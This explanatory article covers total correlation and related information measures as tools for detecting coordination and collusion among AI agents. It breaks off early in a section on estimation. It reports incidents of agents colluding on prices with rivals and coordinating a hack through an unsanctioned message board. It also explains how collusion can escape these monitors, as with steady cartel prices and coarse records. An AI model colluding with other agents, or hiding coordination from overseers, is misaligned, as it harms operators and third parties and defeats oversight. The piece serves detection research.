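# Total correlation as a single measure of dependence among AI agents: what it shows and what it hides

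## What total correlation measures

Total correlation is a quantity from information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty and communication. It measures how far the joint behaviour of a set of variables departs from statistical independence, and it is a single number, usually given in bits. Psychologists have applied it to experimental data, and neuroscientists have applied it to the firing of nerve cells. In AI safety research, the variables are the recorded behaviour of AI agents, which are systems that each make their own choices in a shared setting. Examples include several instances of a language model working as a team or trading in the same market.

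Suppose an overseer holds the logs of four such agents. In every round each agent picks one of two options, and each log on its own looks like a run of fair coin tosses. Yet all four agents might have made the same pick in every round, which the overseer could discover only by comparing the logs. Total correlation is the obvious candidate for measuring this kind of dependence, since it is zero when the agents act independently and rises as their choices become more dependent. Berg, Schneider and Bailey (2026), in *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI*, call it a "natural first summary" of the coupling across a population of agents, but add that a single global number does not identify which agents belong together.

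### Coin flips, entropy and mutual information

When two coins are flipped, their joint distribution gives the probability of each combination: heads-heads, heads-tails, tails-heads and tails-tails. The marginal distribution of one coin gives its probabilities of heads and tails, ignoring the other coin. The coins are independent if the probability of every combination equals the product of the two marginal probabilities. If two fair coins are independent, each combination has probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.

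Suppose a device that copies the first coin replaces the second. Heads-heads and tails-tails each have probability 1/2, and mixed results never occur. Each result on its own is still heads half the time, so the marginal distributions are the same as before and only the joint distribution differs. The overseer has the same problem, because four logs that each look innocent when read separately don't show whether the agents' actions depend on one another.

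Entropy puts a number on uncertainty. For a variable X that takes the value x with probability p(x), it is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A choice among K equally likely options has log₂ K bits, so four options give 2 bits. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47 bits, since a guess of "heads" is usually right, and a coin that always lands heads has none. Applying the entropy formula to combinations of outcomes gives the joint entropy. Two independent fair coins have a joint entropy of 2 bits. A fair coin and its copy have 1 bit, because the first result determines the second.

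Mutual information is the gap between the separate uncertainties and the joint one:

I(X; Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y).

Mutual information measures how many bits of uncertainty about one variable are removed, on average, by knowing the other. For the independent coins it is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 bits, and for the coin and its copy it is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. If the device copies correctly nine times in ten and otherwise shows the opposite face, the joint entropy is 1.47 bits and the mutual information is 0.53 bits. A 90% match therefore gives only about half the maximum, so the value in bits can't be read as the percentage of matches. Mutual information is zero only if the two variables are independent. An ordinary correlation coefficient picks up linear relations, so it can be zero even when the variables are dependent.

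### The definition, in two equal forms

Total correlation carries the same subtraction over to any number of variables. For n agents with recorded choices X₁ to Xₙ, it is the sum of their separate entropies minus the entropy of their joint behaviour:

TC(X₁, …, Xₙ) = H(X₁) + … + H(Xₙ) − H(X₁, …, Xₙ).

With two agents this is simply mutual information. Timme, Alford and colleagues (2011), in *Multivariate information measures*, a review written for experimenters, also give the other standard form:

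TC(X₁, …, Xₙ) = Σ p(x₁, …, xₙ) log₂ [ p(x₁, …, xₙ) / (p(x₁) × … × p(xₙ)) ],

where the sum runs over every combination of choices. This is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how poorly one probability distribution stands in for another. Here it compares the true joint distribution with the product of the marginals, which is the distribution the agents would follow if each kept its own habits but had no statistical tie to the others.

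The two forms agree because the logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms. Averaging log₂ p(x₁, …, xₙ) over the true distribution gives minus the joint entropy, and averaging −log₂ p(xᵢ) gives the entropy of agent i. Adding these terms gives the sum of the agents' entropies minus the joint entropy, which is the first formula.

Data compression gives the most concrete interpretation of total correlation. *Maximum Total Correlation Reinforcement Learning* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the information saved by encoding a whole sequence jointly instead of encoding each variable separately. Suppose the overseer has logs of a thousand rounds from the four agents above. Compressing each log separately takes about 1,000 bits per log, or 4,000 in all. If the four agents always make the same pick, one log is enough to reconstruct the rest, so 1,000 bits are enough for all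 four. The total correlation is the 3,000 bits saved, or 3 bits a round. (The paper uses nats, which are based on the natural logarithm; one nat is about 1.44 bits.) You, Liu and colleagues studied single simulated robots rather than groups. They trained each robot to raise the total correlation among the states and actions within one trajectory, and its movement became more regular, more periodic and more robust to noise, so a high value is not bad in itself.

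Three cases with four agents and fair binary choices show the arithmetic.

| Behaviour of the four agents | Sum of separate entropies | Joint entropy | Total correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 4 bits | 4 bits | 0 bits |
| One agent copies another; the rest independent | 4 bits | 3 bits | 1 bit |
| All four make the same choice | 4 bits | 1 bit | 3 bits |

The left-hand sum is the same in every case, since each agent alone always looks like a fair coin. The second formula gives the same answers. When all four agents agree, the combination 0000 has probability 1/2, whereas independent agents would produce it with probability 1/16. The ratio is 8, and log₂ 8 is 3. The same holds for 1111, so the total correlation is 3 bits. With one copying pair, eight of the sixteen combinations remain possible, each with probability 1/8 instead of 1/16, so the ratio is 2 and the total correlation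 is 1 bit. dit's *Total Correlation*, part of the documentation for a software library that computes such measures, lists 1, 2 and 3 bits for two, three and four fair bits that all copy one another.

All of this assumes that the overseer knows the true probabilities. In practice, the overseer has only counts from logs, and estimating probabilities from them introduces errors.

### Properties

Most of what is useful about total correlation follows from one identity. Bring the agents in one at a time, in any order, and ask of each newcomer how much the agents already present reveal about it. The answers add up to the total:

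TC(X₁, …, Xₙ) = I(X₁; X₂) + I(X₁, X₂; X₃) + … + I(X₁, …, Xₙ₋₁; Xₙ).

This follows from the chain rule of entropy, by which the joint entropy equals the entropy of the first agent, plus that of the second given the first, plus that of the third given the first two, and so on. When we subtract this from the sum of the separate entropies, each agent after the first contributes its entropy minus its entropy given the earlier agents, which is its mutual information with them. For the four agents that always agree, the sum is 1 + 1 + 1. Taking the agents in a different order may change the individual terms but not their sum.

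Total correlation is easy to confuse with the pairwise sum, which adds up the mutual information of every pair of agents. Four agents that all agree form six pairs with 1 bit each, so their total correlation is 3 bits but their pairwise sum is 6, because it counts the same shared bit repeatedly. The pairwise sum can also be zero when agents are dependent. If two agents toss independent fair coins and a third chooses 1 exactly when the other two differ, any two of the three choices are independent, so the pairwise sum is zero. The total correlation is 1 bit, because the three separate entropies add up to 3 bits, while the joint entropy is 2 bits since any two choices determine the third.

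Total correlation is never negative, because each of its terms is a mutual information. Learning what other agents did cannot, on average, make an overseer more uncertain about the next one. The total is zero only when every term is zero, which requires all the agents to be independent of one another. A positive value shows only that some of the agents are dependent. Jakulin and Bratko, in *Quantifying and Visualizing Attribute Interactions*, point out that one dependent pair makes the total positive even if everything else is independent, so a positive value does not justify claiming an interaction among the whole set. The middle row of the table is such a case.

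Adding an agent to the record never lowers total correlation, because each new agent adds a term that is either positive or, if the agent is unrelated to the others, zero. In principle, an overseer could therefore record a thousand independent agents alongside a colluding pair without diluting the pair's contribution. However, raw values from groups of different sizes aren't comparable, because fifty agents with a faint common tendency can easily score higher than three agents that always act alike.

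If each of n agents has K possible actions, the total correlation is at most (n − 1) log₂ K bits. The sum above has n − 1 terms, and each is at most the entropy of the newcomer, which cannot exceed log₂ K. For four agents with two options the limit is 3 bits, which the copying agents reach; for ten agents with four options it is 18 bits. Merkh and Montúfar (2019), in *Factorized Mutual Information Maximization*, explain that reaching the maximum requires each variable to be diverse on its own yet predictable from the others. Agents that rarely vary fall far short of this limit, however closely they follow one another. Total correlation also cannot exceed the sum of the separate entropies minus the largest of them, because the joint entropy is at least as large as the entropy of the most variable agent. Ten agents that each pick the same option 99% of the time have entropies of about 0.08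 bits each, so even if they all deviate in the same rounds, their total correlation is only 0.73 bits.

Total correlation doesn't depend on what the actions are called, because entropy depends only on probabilities, and relabelling one agent's options changes none of them. An agent that always does the opposite of its neighbour therefore counts exactly like one that always does the same. Merkh and Montúfar give the number of joint distributions that maximize total correlation as (K!)ⁿ⁻¹ for n agents with K options each. For four agents with two options there are eight, and only one of them is plain agreement. In the others, some agents match and some invert, as when the group alternates between the combinations 0101 and 1010. With four options the number is 13,824. Agents therefore can't conceal their dependence from an overseer by using a private code, where "wait" from one goes with "buy"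 from another. But agents that sensibly split a job to avoid duplicating each other's work can score as high as agents that all set the same price, and an overseer can't distinguish the two cases from total correlation alone.

### Names, and a namesake that can be negative

The idea comes from psychology. McGill (1954), in *Multivariate information transmission*, proposed transmitted information as a simple way to measure and test association in tables with many dimensions. According to Jakulin and Bratko, McGill described the quantity without naming it, and Satosi Watanabe was among the first to discuss it in detail, in 1960. Watanabe coined the term "total correlation", as *Multi-variate correlation and mixtures of product measures* (2018) notes. It is also called multi-information in much of the mathematical literature, multivariate constraint in the work of the psychologist Wendell Garner,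 and integration or stochastic interaction in neuroscience. Some writers call it redundancy, an unfortunate choice because that word now usually means information that several variables each carry, as when agents copy one another.

The term "multivariate mutual information" is ambiguous. *Deep Deterministic Nonlinear ICA via Total Correlation Minimization with Matrix-Based Entropy Functional* (2026) uses it for total correlation, but many other authors use it for interaction information, a different quantity that McGill introduced in the same 1954 paper. According to the abstract of *Information of Interactions in Complex Systems*, several authors have since reinvented McGill's measure and given it various names and interpretations.

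The two quantities grow out of different readings of mutual information, as Timme and colleagues explain. One can see mutual information as the distance of a joint distribution from independence, and extending that idea to more variables gives total correlation. Or one can see it as what one variable reveals about another. McGill extended this second idea by asking how the link between two variables changes once a third is known:

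II(X; Y; Z) = I(X; Y | Z) − I(X; Y),

where I(X; Y | Z) is the mutual information of X and Y that remains when Z is known. Nothing prevents this difference from being negative. Jakulin and Bratko give the example of rain and lightning, which go together until one learns that there is a storm; after that, the rain adds nothing to a guess about the lightning. For three agents that all copy one fair coin, the interaction information is −1 bit. For the three agents in which one chooses 1 exactly when the other two differ, it is +1 bit. The negative value marks redundancy and the positive one synergy, meaning information that appears only when several agents are considered together. To make matters worse, part of the literature defines the measure with the opposite sign for three variables. (O-information, a later measure of whether redundancy or synergy prevails in a group, carries a sign as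 well.)

For three variables, total correlation equals the sum of the three pairwise mutual informations plus the interaction information. The copying agents therefore have a total correlation of 3 − 1 = 2 bits, and the agents with the "differ" rule have 0 + 1 = 1 bit.

Confusing total correlation with interaction information can do real damage, because interaction information can be zero even when the variables are far from independent. Jakulin and Bratko construct such a case, which is easy to restate in terms of agents. Three agents have the options 0, 1 and 2. In about 77% of rounds they use only 0 and 1 and follow the "differ" rule, and in the remaining 23% all three choose 2. The synergy of the common rounds cancels the redundancy of the rare ones, so the interaction information is almost exactly zero. The total correlation of the same three agents is about 2.3 bits, against a maximum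 of 3.2. An overseer who misunderstood which measure a paper meant by "multivariate mutual information" might conclude that these agents are unrelated. When the name is ambiguous, a reader can check the formula, since total correlation subtracts one joint entropy from a sum of separate entropies.

### Dependence, coordination and collusion

Everything so far concerns statistical dependence, which is a fact about frequencies, but the overseer cares about coordination and collusion. Coordination means that the agents' choices fit together, for good or ill, whether or not they communicate. Collusion is coordination toward an end that the operator or the rules do not allow.

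Suppose two shop agents each set a high or a low price every morning, each price equally often. In the first case, both agents read the same report of wholesale costs and set the same price in response. In the second, one person owns both shops and has asked the agents to take turns charging the low price while the other charges the high one. In the third, the agents work for competing shops and have agreed, without their owners' knowledge, to raise and lower prices together. The total correlation of the prices is 1 bit in all three cases. Only the third is collusion, because of what the agents were permitted to do and why they did it, and the joint distribution of prices includes neither.

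Dependence without coordination is likely to be common among AI agents. Berg and colleagues list common training data, shared prompts, a shared environment and similar reward pressures as ordinary sources of similar behaviour. Instances of a single language model share most of these from the outset. The survey *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) says in a footnote that correlation between decisions is necessary but not sufficient for agents to work together, since it may also come from a common cause. The usual remedy is conditional total correlation, which measures the dependence that remains once a stated variable, such as a shared input, is known. Correlation is not always necessary, however. Two competitors that settle on one high price and never change it are colluding in the ordinary sense, but their prices do not vary, so they have no entropy and show no correlation.

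Definitions of collusion differ on what else it requires. *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (2025) requires that the agents act secretly, depart from the designer's intended rules, and benefit at the expense of others. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* defines AI collusion more broadly as unwanted cooperation between AI systems, which includes agents whose interests never conflicted but who jointly pursue something their operators do not want. Both works distinguish explicit collusion, which involves communication, from tacit collusion, which does not, though the survey doubts that this distinction will remain workable for agents whose ways of communicating may look nothing like ours. The broader definition suits an overseer better, because an overseer has reason to worry about a forbidden joint outcome whether or not anyone kept it secret.

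Agents can also collude without being instructed to. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) describes a case that the testing company Andon Labs reported in February 2026. In a simulated business where language models compete as sellers, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common price levels to rival agents on its own initiative and later noted that "my pricing coordination worked."

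### The demand for group-level detection

In that simulation the model left a written trace, but overseers cannot count on one. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026) tested their detectors on several environments, including some where collusion arose without instruction. In one of these, agents put the coordination into words in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes, so a monitor searching transcripts for incriminating sentences would have found almost nothing.

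In a serious incident outside the laboratory, OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned shared message board to coordinate a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that roughly 700 agents were involved, all of which should have been isolated from one another.

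Funders have concluded that checking agents one by one may not be enough. The call for proposals in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Multi-Agent Oversight and Control* describes collusion and cascading failures as "fundamentally population-level phenomena". It asks for tools that can detect undesirable or unanticipated coordination when the overseer sees only part of what the agents do and say to each other.

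Collusion is hard to detect partly because the overseer does not know in advance which agents might be colluding, and a population of n agents contains 2ⁿ − n − 1 subgroups of two or more. Ten agents have 1,013 such subgroups, and twenty have more than a million. Rose and colleagues therefore treat detection as a joint inference over all the agents. They train a probe, a simple classifier, to detect signs of collusion in each model's internal activations, and then combine the scores across the group rather than computing total correlation. Much of total correlation's appeal is that it requires no examples of collusion to learn from and no guess about the subgroup, because dependence within any subgroup raises the total for the whole population. Still, Rose and colleagues know of no test for an unknown colluding subgroup that is the most powerful for every group size and signal strength, and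 no single statistic performed best across all tasks in their experiments. There is no reason to expect that total correlation would perform best in every case either.

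## Choosing what to record, and the coordination each choice misses

An overseer computes total correlation from a table with a column for each agent and a row for each occasion on which the agents acted. The overseer first has to decide which agents to include, which behaviour to record and in how much detail, what counts as an occasion, and whether the entries in a row should come from the same moment. Two overseers watching the same agents can make different choices and get 0 bits and 3 bits, both calculated correctly.

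### Which agents, and which part of their behaviour

Recording a column for every agent that could take part is the safe choice in principle, because an extra column never lowers the total correlation, while a missing one removes whatever that agent shared with the rest. Omitting one agent can reduce the total correlation to zero, as with the "differ" rule from the previous section, where any two of the three agents are independent. But more columns require more data. Ten agents with two options each have 1,024 joint outcomes and twenty have over a million, so the logs soon become too short to estimate the probabilities.

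It isn't always obvious what counts as one agent. If a single model instance posts under two user names, its two columns will depend on each other even without collusion. A sensible rule is to use one column for each unit that has its own memory and instructions.

Bids, votes and prices are natural choices to record. They take few values, an agent cannot take part without producing them, and the harm from collusion usually passes through them. Tool calls, an agent's requests to outside software to search, run code or change a file, also show how the agents worked toward a result. Messages contain the most detail about plans, but someone has to sort free text into categories first, and an agent that expects a reader can choose its words. Hidden states may contain what an agent never writes down, which is why Rose and colleagues present them as a complement to transcripts and Berg and colleagues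 compute dependence from them directly. However, only an overseer with access to the model's internals can read them, and each one is a long list of numbers rather than a choice among options.

Whether agents appear to collude can depend on whether their actions or their messages are recorded. In *Colosseum*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) set teams of language-model agents cooperative tasks such as scheduling meetings, assigning software tickets and transferring hospital patients. They gave two agents in a team a private channel, with no instruction to misuse it, and compared these runs with others in which everybody used one public channel. They measured the pair's advantage from its actions, as how much less reward the two missed, on average, than their teammates did. A language model rated the messages for collusion from 0 to 5. With the private channel, the pair's advantage rose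 in 11 of 19 models, but the message rating rose by a point or more in only 2. The 11 are weak evidence of collusion, since an increase of any size counted and chance alone would produce one in about half of the models. Stronger evidence comes from runs in which the pair was told to maximize its own joint reward. The advantage rose in 15 of the 19 models, and the message rating rose by a point or more in 15 as well. Yet the two scores were almost unrelated across models (a correlation of −0.14), so a high message rating was a poor guide to which pairs had gained most.

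Nakamura and colleagues also describe "collusion on paper", in which agents plan to collude in their messages but then often choose non-collusive actions. They did not compute total correlation, but their finding implies that it could be high for messages and low for actions from the same runs.

An overseer can record several kinds of behaviour at once. Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues (2026), in *CASPIAN*, logged messages, shared memory, tool use and execution in teams of language-model agents to detect attacks that spread from one agent to the next. Attacks through conversation showed up first in the messages and only later in shared memory. Attacks through tools appeared mostly in the tool and execution records, so a log of messages alone would probably have revealed little of them. In teams running on AutoGen, a common framework for such agents, the detector caught 87% of attacks at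 a false-alarm rate of 5%, against 71% for a language model that read the whole transcript afterwards. The two methods differ in much more than the number of records they use, so the gap does not measure how much the extra records helped. The detector uses a form of transfer entropy, a directed measure explained below, rather than total correlation.

### How coarsely to code the record

A price can go into the table to the cent, to the dollar, or as "high" or "low". Coarser coding of an agent's behaviour can lower total correlation or leave it unchanged, but it can never raise it. This is the data processing inequality, which *Erasure Multiple Descriptions* (2010) states for total correlation itself. The proof is short. Put the agent whose record we want to coarsen last in the chain from the previous section, so that

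TC(X₁, …, Xₙ) = TC(X₁, …, Xₙ₋₁) + I(X₁, …, Xₙ₋₁; Xₙ).

The first term does not involve the last agent. Replacing Xₙ with a function f(Xₙ) cannot increase the second term, because f(Xₙ) is computed from Xₙ alone and so adds no information about the other agents. The same argument applies to each agent in turn.

Coarse recording can hide all of the dependence between agents. Suppose two sellers choose the dollar part of their prices independently but always end on the same two digits, drawn at random from 00 to 99. Their prices share log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits when recorded to the cent, but none when rounded down to the dollar. A zero from a coarse table therefore does not prove independence. A positive value is still a lower bound on the dependence in the full behaviour, provided the overseer has enough data. *Bootstrap Methods for the Empirical Study of Decision-Making and Information Flows* (2013)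 uses this lower bound for social data, where a code with only four states represents the condition of a whole province.

The guarantee holds only if each agent's behavior is recoded separately. If two sellers set prices independently and each price is recorded as its difference from the average of the two, one difference is always the negative of the other. The recoding has created perfect dependence between independent agents. Ranking the sellers by price also creates dependence, since only one can be the cheapest.

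Very fine coding causes a different problem, because the measured dependence can grow without limit. If two sellers always charge the same price, and that price is equally likely to fall in any of 1,024 narrow bands, they share 10 bits. Each halving of the band width adds another bit, so for a truly continuous price the mutual information is infinite. With four such sellers, each halving adds 3 bits to the total correlation. Schreiber notes in *Measuring Information Transfer* that mutual information settles at a finite value when the link between two variables is noisy but diverges when the link is deterministic. For two variables with a joint normal distribution and a correlation coefficient of ρ, the value is −½ log₂(1 − ρ²), which gives 1.2 bits at ρ = 0.9, 2.8 bits at 0.99 and 4.5 bits at 0.999.

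On a computer the value stays finite because numbers have limited precision, but it then depends as much on the number format as on the agents. This is a practical problem for hidden states. Two instances of one model that process the same text compute nearly the same numbers, so their dependence is very large even if they have never communicated. A value in bits from such records means little unless the overseer also reports the resolution.

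In the experiment in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025), ten language-model agents each propose a whole number, and the sum has to hit a hidden target. The agents cannot communicate, do not know the group's size, and learn only whether the sum was too high or too low. Riedl recorded each guess as its deviation from an equal share of the target. Because the target is fixed within a game, subtracting a share of it only relabels the guesses, whereas subtracting their average would create dependence among them. He then sorted the deviations into two bins, and into three as a check. With ten agents, two bins give 1,024 possible combinations and three give 59,049, far more than the rounds in a game, so he analysed pairs and triplets of agents instead of the whole group. He computed parts of a time-delayed mutual information, not total correlation.

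### What counts as one sample

A row of the table can record a round, a day, a conversation or a complete run of the system. Short rows give the overseer many samples from a single log, but pooling them assumes that every row comes from the same source under the same conditions. That assumption fails when agents learn or their circumstances change.

Suppose two agents never interact. Each chooses option 1 with a probability of 90% in the first half of the log and 10% in the second, and within each half their choices are independent. Over the whole log, each agent chooses option 1 half of the time, but the two agree in 82% of rounds, so the pooled table shows 0.32 bits of mutual information. More data won't remove this value, because the dependence in the pooled table is real. It arises because both agents became less likely to choose option 1 at the same time.

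Papadopoulos and Psannis (2026), in *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, measured how badly this can mislead. They trained agents in two games, a social dilemma and a coordination race, and paired agents from separate runs, which could not have influenced one another. Like many learning systems, the agents explored at random early in training and less as it went on. A test of transfer entropy against shuffled data, designed to report influence falsely 5% of the time, reported it in 100% of the pairs in the first game and 99.95% in the second. Discarding the early phase lowered the error rate to 3.05% in the first game but only to 11.8% in the second. Shuffling records only within blocks of training time, which keeps the common drift in the comparison data, worked in both games, with error rates of 5.25% and 5.50%. With this method, the error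 rate was still 9.8% in a version of the social dilemma with four learning agents instead of one.

Recording one row per run avoids the problem, since each run starts afresh, but it also changes what total correlation measures. Suppose two agents each choose a first option independently at random, then alternate between the same two options forever. Within one run, they always match or always differ, so a table of rounds gives 1 bit. Across many runs, their choices in a given round, such as round 20, match half the time, so a table of runs gives 0 bits. The second answer is the right one if the overseer wants to know whether the agents affect each other. But runs are expensive, and an overseer watching a deployed system may have only one.

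### At the same moment or with a delay

Suppose agent A tosses a fair coin in every round and agent B repeats A's previous choice. In any one round, B's choice comes from the previous toss and A's from a new one, so the two are independent and their same-moment total correlation is 0. If the overseer moves B's column up by one row, each of A's choices is paired with B's next choice, and their total correlation is 1 bit.

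Time-delayed mutual information, I(Aₜ; Bₜ₊₁), is the mutual information between one agent's behaviour and another's later behaviour. A delay suits agents that react to visible moves, such as sellers who read yesterday's prices, while recording the same moment suits agents that follow a common signal or a plan made in advance. Riedl used a delay of one round because agents that all respond to "too high" feedback in the same way swing together from one round to the next.

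When the delay is unknown, the overseer can try several, but each additional one raises the chance of finding a high value by accident. The overseer can also make each entry a short history. If an entry covers two rounds, A's entry and B's entry share one coin toss, and the ordinary total correlation of the new table is 1 bit. This works whichever agent leads, but a history of five binary choices has 32 possible values for each agent, so the overseer again needs more data.

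A delay does not separate reaction from habit. In one of Schreiber's simulations, neighbouring units settled into a regular alternation between two states. Their mutual information was 1 bit, although nothing passed between them any more. An overseer who finds that A's choices predict B's next ones has to allow for how well B's own past already predicts them. Schreiber's transfer entropy makes this allowance:

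T(A → B) = H(Bₜ₊₁ | Bₜ) − H(Bₜ₊₁ | Aₜ, Bₜ),

where H(X | Y) is the entropy of X that remains once Y is known. Longer histories can take the place of the single previous step. *A primer on information theory, with applications to neuroscience* (2013) explains it as a conditional mutual information: what the source reveals about the next state of the destination beyond what the destination's own past contains.

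For the imitator, the transfer entropy from A to B is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. From B to A it is 1 − 1 = 0, because nothing predicts A's next toss. For two agents that alternate by habit, it is 0 − 0 = 0 in both directions. Because transfer entropy accounts for habit, it can also detect a link that time-delayed mutual information misses. If B keeps its last choice whenever A chose 0 and switches whenever A chose 1, A's choice alone doesn't help predict B's next one, so the time-delayed mutual information is 0. But A's choice and B's last choice together determine B's next one, so the transfer entropy is 1 bit.

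Venkatesh and colleagues apply the idea to each ordered pair of agents and each kind of record. They compute how much the first agent's activity reveals about the second agent's, given a running average of the second agent's earlier states. Because this measure has a direction, they can also use it, unlike any symmetric measure, to estimate where an attack entered the team and which agents passed it on.

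Transfer entropy can't replace total correlation. In its basic form it covers only two agents. It can be positive without influence, for example when both agents follow the same news feed and one is slower. Schreiber found more transfer from heart rate to breathing than the reverse in a sleeping patient, but acknowledged that both might be responding to a common trigger. Transfer entropy also misses some coordination that a same-moment table shows. If two sellers take turns at the low price, their same-moment total correlation is 1 bit, but their transfer entropy is 0 because each seller's own past already predicts its next price perfectly. Transfer entropy is also 0 for two agents that follow a new random signal each round, because neither agent's past helps to predict anything.

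### Conduct that never varies

When agents never vary their actions, total correlation cannot detect their coordination at any delay. Four sellers that always charge the cartel price have a total correlation of 0 bits, like the two competitors in the previous section that never changed their price.

A cartel that colludes in nearly every round also has a low total correlation. Suppose all four agents follow one signal, which tells them in each round either to charge the cartel price or to compete. Their total correlation is three times the entropy of the signal. If they collude in half of the rounds, this is 3 bits. At 90% it is 1.41 bits, and at 99% it is 3 × 0.081 = 0.24 bits. Above one half, the more often they collude, the lower their total correlation. An overseer who plotted the value over time could therefore think the cartel was breaking up when it was colluding more often.

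Economists who look for cartels among human firms treat unusually stable prices as a warning. The best-known version of this test comes from *A Variance Screen for Collusion* (Abrantes-Metz, Froeb and colleagues, 2005; journal version 2006), which studied firms that had rigged bids to sell frozen perch to a US military purchasing office in Philadelphia. After the conspiracy collapsed, the average price fell by 16%, from $3.54 to $2.97 a pound, but the standard deviation of the price rose by 263%, from about 8 cents to 28. The cost of fresh perch became 52% more variable, which is too little to explain the change. In theory, a cartel's prices should be stable because agreeing on every price change is difficult, and because members may pass on only part of their cost changes to avoid notice.

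The evidence that the screen detects collusion is weaker than its reputation suggests. Abrantes-Metz and colleagues applied it to 279 petrol stations around Louisville, Kentucky, looking for clusters of neighbouring stations with high and unusually steady prices, and found none. They acknowledge that this could mean either that the stations competed or that the screen failed. They also describe a US Department of Justice unit that searched for identical bids in the 1970s and uncovered no conspiracies in six years. *Simple Statistical Screens to Detect Bid Rigging* (Imhof, 2017) did find lower variance among the bids of a known Swiss cartel, but this was variance within a tender, not over time. Harrington (2006) treats such screens as grounds for closer investigation, not for prosecution.

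An overseer of AI agents can use the screen for low variance to catch coordination that total correlation misses. A cartel with one fixed price has no variance, so its total correlation is zero. If four sellers instead set their prices by a common coin toss each morning, their prices vary and their total correlation is 3 bits. Calculating total correlation already requires the entropy of each agent, so the overseer can report these entropies beside the total and investigate any that are suspiciously low. Low entropy has to be judged against a benchmark, such as the same agents at an earlier time or other agents at the same task, because it can have innocent causes. Prices are also steady when costs are steady, and well-behaved agents that always refuse a harmful request have zero entropy too.

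### Agreement without communication

People who cannot talk to each other often meet by choosing whatever stands out. The economist Thomas Schelling called such choices focal points. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, tested more than 20 language models for this ability, using 28 multiple-choice questions that other researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Each model answered each question 30 times under each of three random orders of the options. In one version it picked an option, in another it guessed a partner's choice, and in a third it earned points only if it matched its partner's choice.

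The study scores the answers with a coordination index, the probability that two answers drawn at random are the same. If mⱼ of n answers name option j, the index is

CI = Σ mⱼ(mⱼ − 1) / (n(n − 1)).

Multiplying it by the number of options gives a normalized index, which is about 1 when the answers are spread evenly and equals the number of options when all of them agree. In the version that rewarded a match, people averaged 1.85 on the Amsterdam questions and 2.18 on the Nottingham ones. Llama models compared with one another scored 2.24 and 2.50, and Qwen models 1.92 and 2.14. Groups that mixed model families did less well and fell clearly behind people on the Nottingham questions. More reasoning did not help, and one model often wrote long justifications and then took the first option on its list.

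A hint about culture did help. One question offered five times of the week, and people mostly chose Saturday night. When the prompt placed the model and its partner in Nottingham, the models chose Saturday night nearly every time. Their normalized index was 4.74 out of 5, which means two answers drawn at random would agree about 95% of the time.

The total correlation of these answers is still zero because the runs were separate. For a given question and prompt, knowing one answer doesn't help predict another if the model's preferences are already known. If each of two agents independently chooses option j with probability pⱼ, the expected index is Σ pⱼ², which can be as high as 1, but the total correlation is 0 for any probabilities. The reverse can also happen, as four cases with two agents and five options show.

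| Behaviour of the two agents | Probability of a match | Total correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Each chooses at random, independently | 0.2 | 0 bits |
| Both always choose Saturday night | 1 | 0 bits |
| One chooses at random, the other copies it at once | 1 | 2.32 bits |
| One chooses at random, the other takes the next option on the list | 0 | 2.32 bits |

The result also depends on what counts as a row. Suppose the overseer pools many different questions and codes each answer by its place on a five-item list that both agents see, and the obvious answer falls equally often in each place. Two agents that always give the obvious answer then have the maximum total correlation of 2.32 bits, all of it due to the question they both received. A match index and total correlation measure different things, and an overseer who cares about agents converging on one action without contact needs the index.

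Sometimes there aren't enough rows for either. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 30 agents that started a software project at the same time, 18 of which gave their branch of the code the same name. The coincidence is striking, but it happened once, and one row isn't enough to estimate a joint distribution.

### A pricing game with and without a private channel

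The same Anthropic report, from August 2026, includes an experiment in which the agents did collude. Between three and eight agents played a Bertrand pricing game, in which sellers of the same product compete by setting prices. All had the same wholesale price, and each aimed to maximize its own profit. With a private channel, they began to collude almost at once. In the first round, one agent pointed out that wholesale cost was 10 for everyone and warned that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". By round 3, the agents had explicitly agreed on price floors. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents still colluded, matching each other's prices to the penny through a public board of listings.

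Anthropic reported the collusion but no measure of dependence. The design still makes it possible to work out what total correlation would show for a given use of the price floor. If every agent charged exactly the floor price from round 3 on, prices stopped varying and the total correlation of the later rounds is 0. If four sellers in a 30-round game all charge a low price in the first two rounds and the floor price in the other 28, their total correlation over the whole game is 3 × 0.353 = 1.06 bits, all of it from the one joint price change. Honest sellers could have produced the same figure by responding to a rise in the wholesale price after round 2.

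If the agents instead treated the floor as a minimum and chose freely above it, their prices could vary widely and still be independent. Total correlation would again be 0, even though entropy would be high. An agreement that changes only how each agent behaves individually does not show up in total correlation.

The version without a private channel would look different while prices were still moving. Agents that read the board and then match its prices react with a delay, so time-delayed mutual information or transfer entropy could be positive even in rounds where the same-moment value is low. Once all the agents had settled on one price, each of these measures would return to 0. Identical prices are not suspicious in themselves, because textbook theory predicts that honest sellers with equal costs in a Bertrand game will undercut one another until they all charge that cost. An overseer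 can tell the two outcomes apart by how far the common price lies above 10, which the average price shows and total correlation leaves out.

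## Estimating the number from limited data

The obvious way to estimate total correlation from a log is to count how often each choice and each combination of choices occurs, divide the counts by the number of rounds, and put these frequencies into the formula. The result, called the plug-in estimate, is almost always positive, even when the agents are independent.

### Why independent agents look dependent

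Suppose two agents toss independent fair coins for eight rounds. Each of the four combinations is expected to occur twice, but the actual counts will usually differ. If 00 occurs three times, 01 once, and 10 and 11 twice each, the plug-in estimate of their mutual information is 0.05 bits, although the true value is zero.

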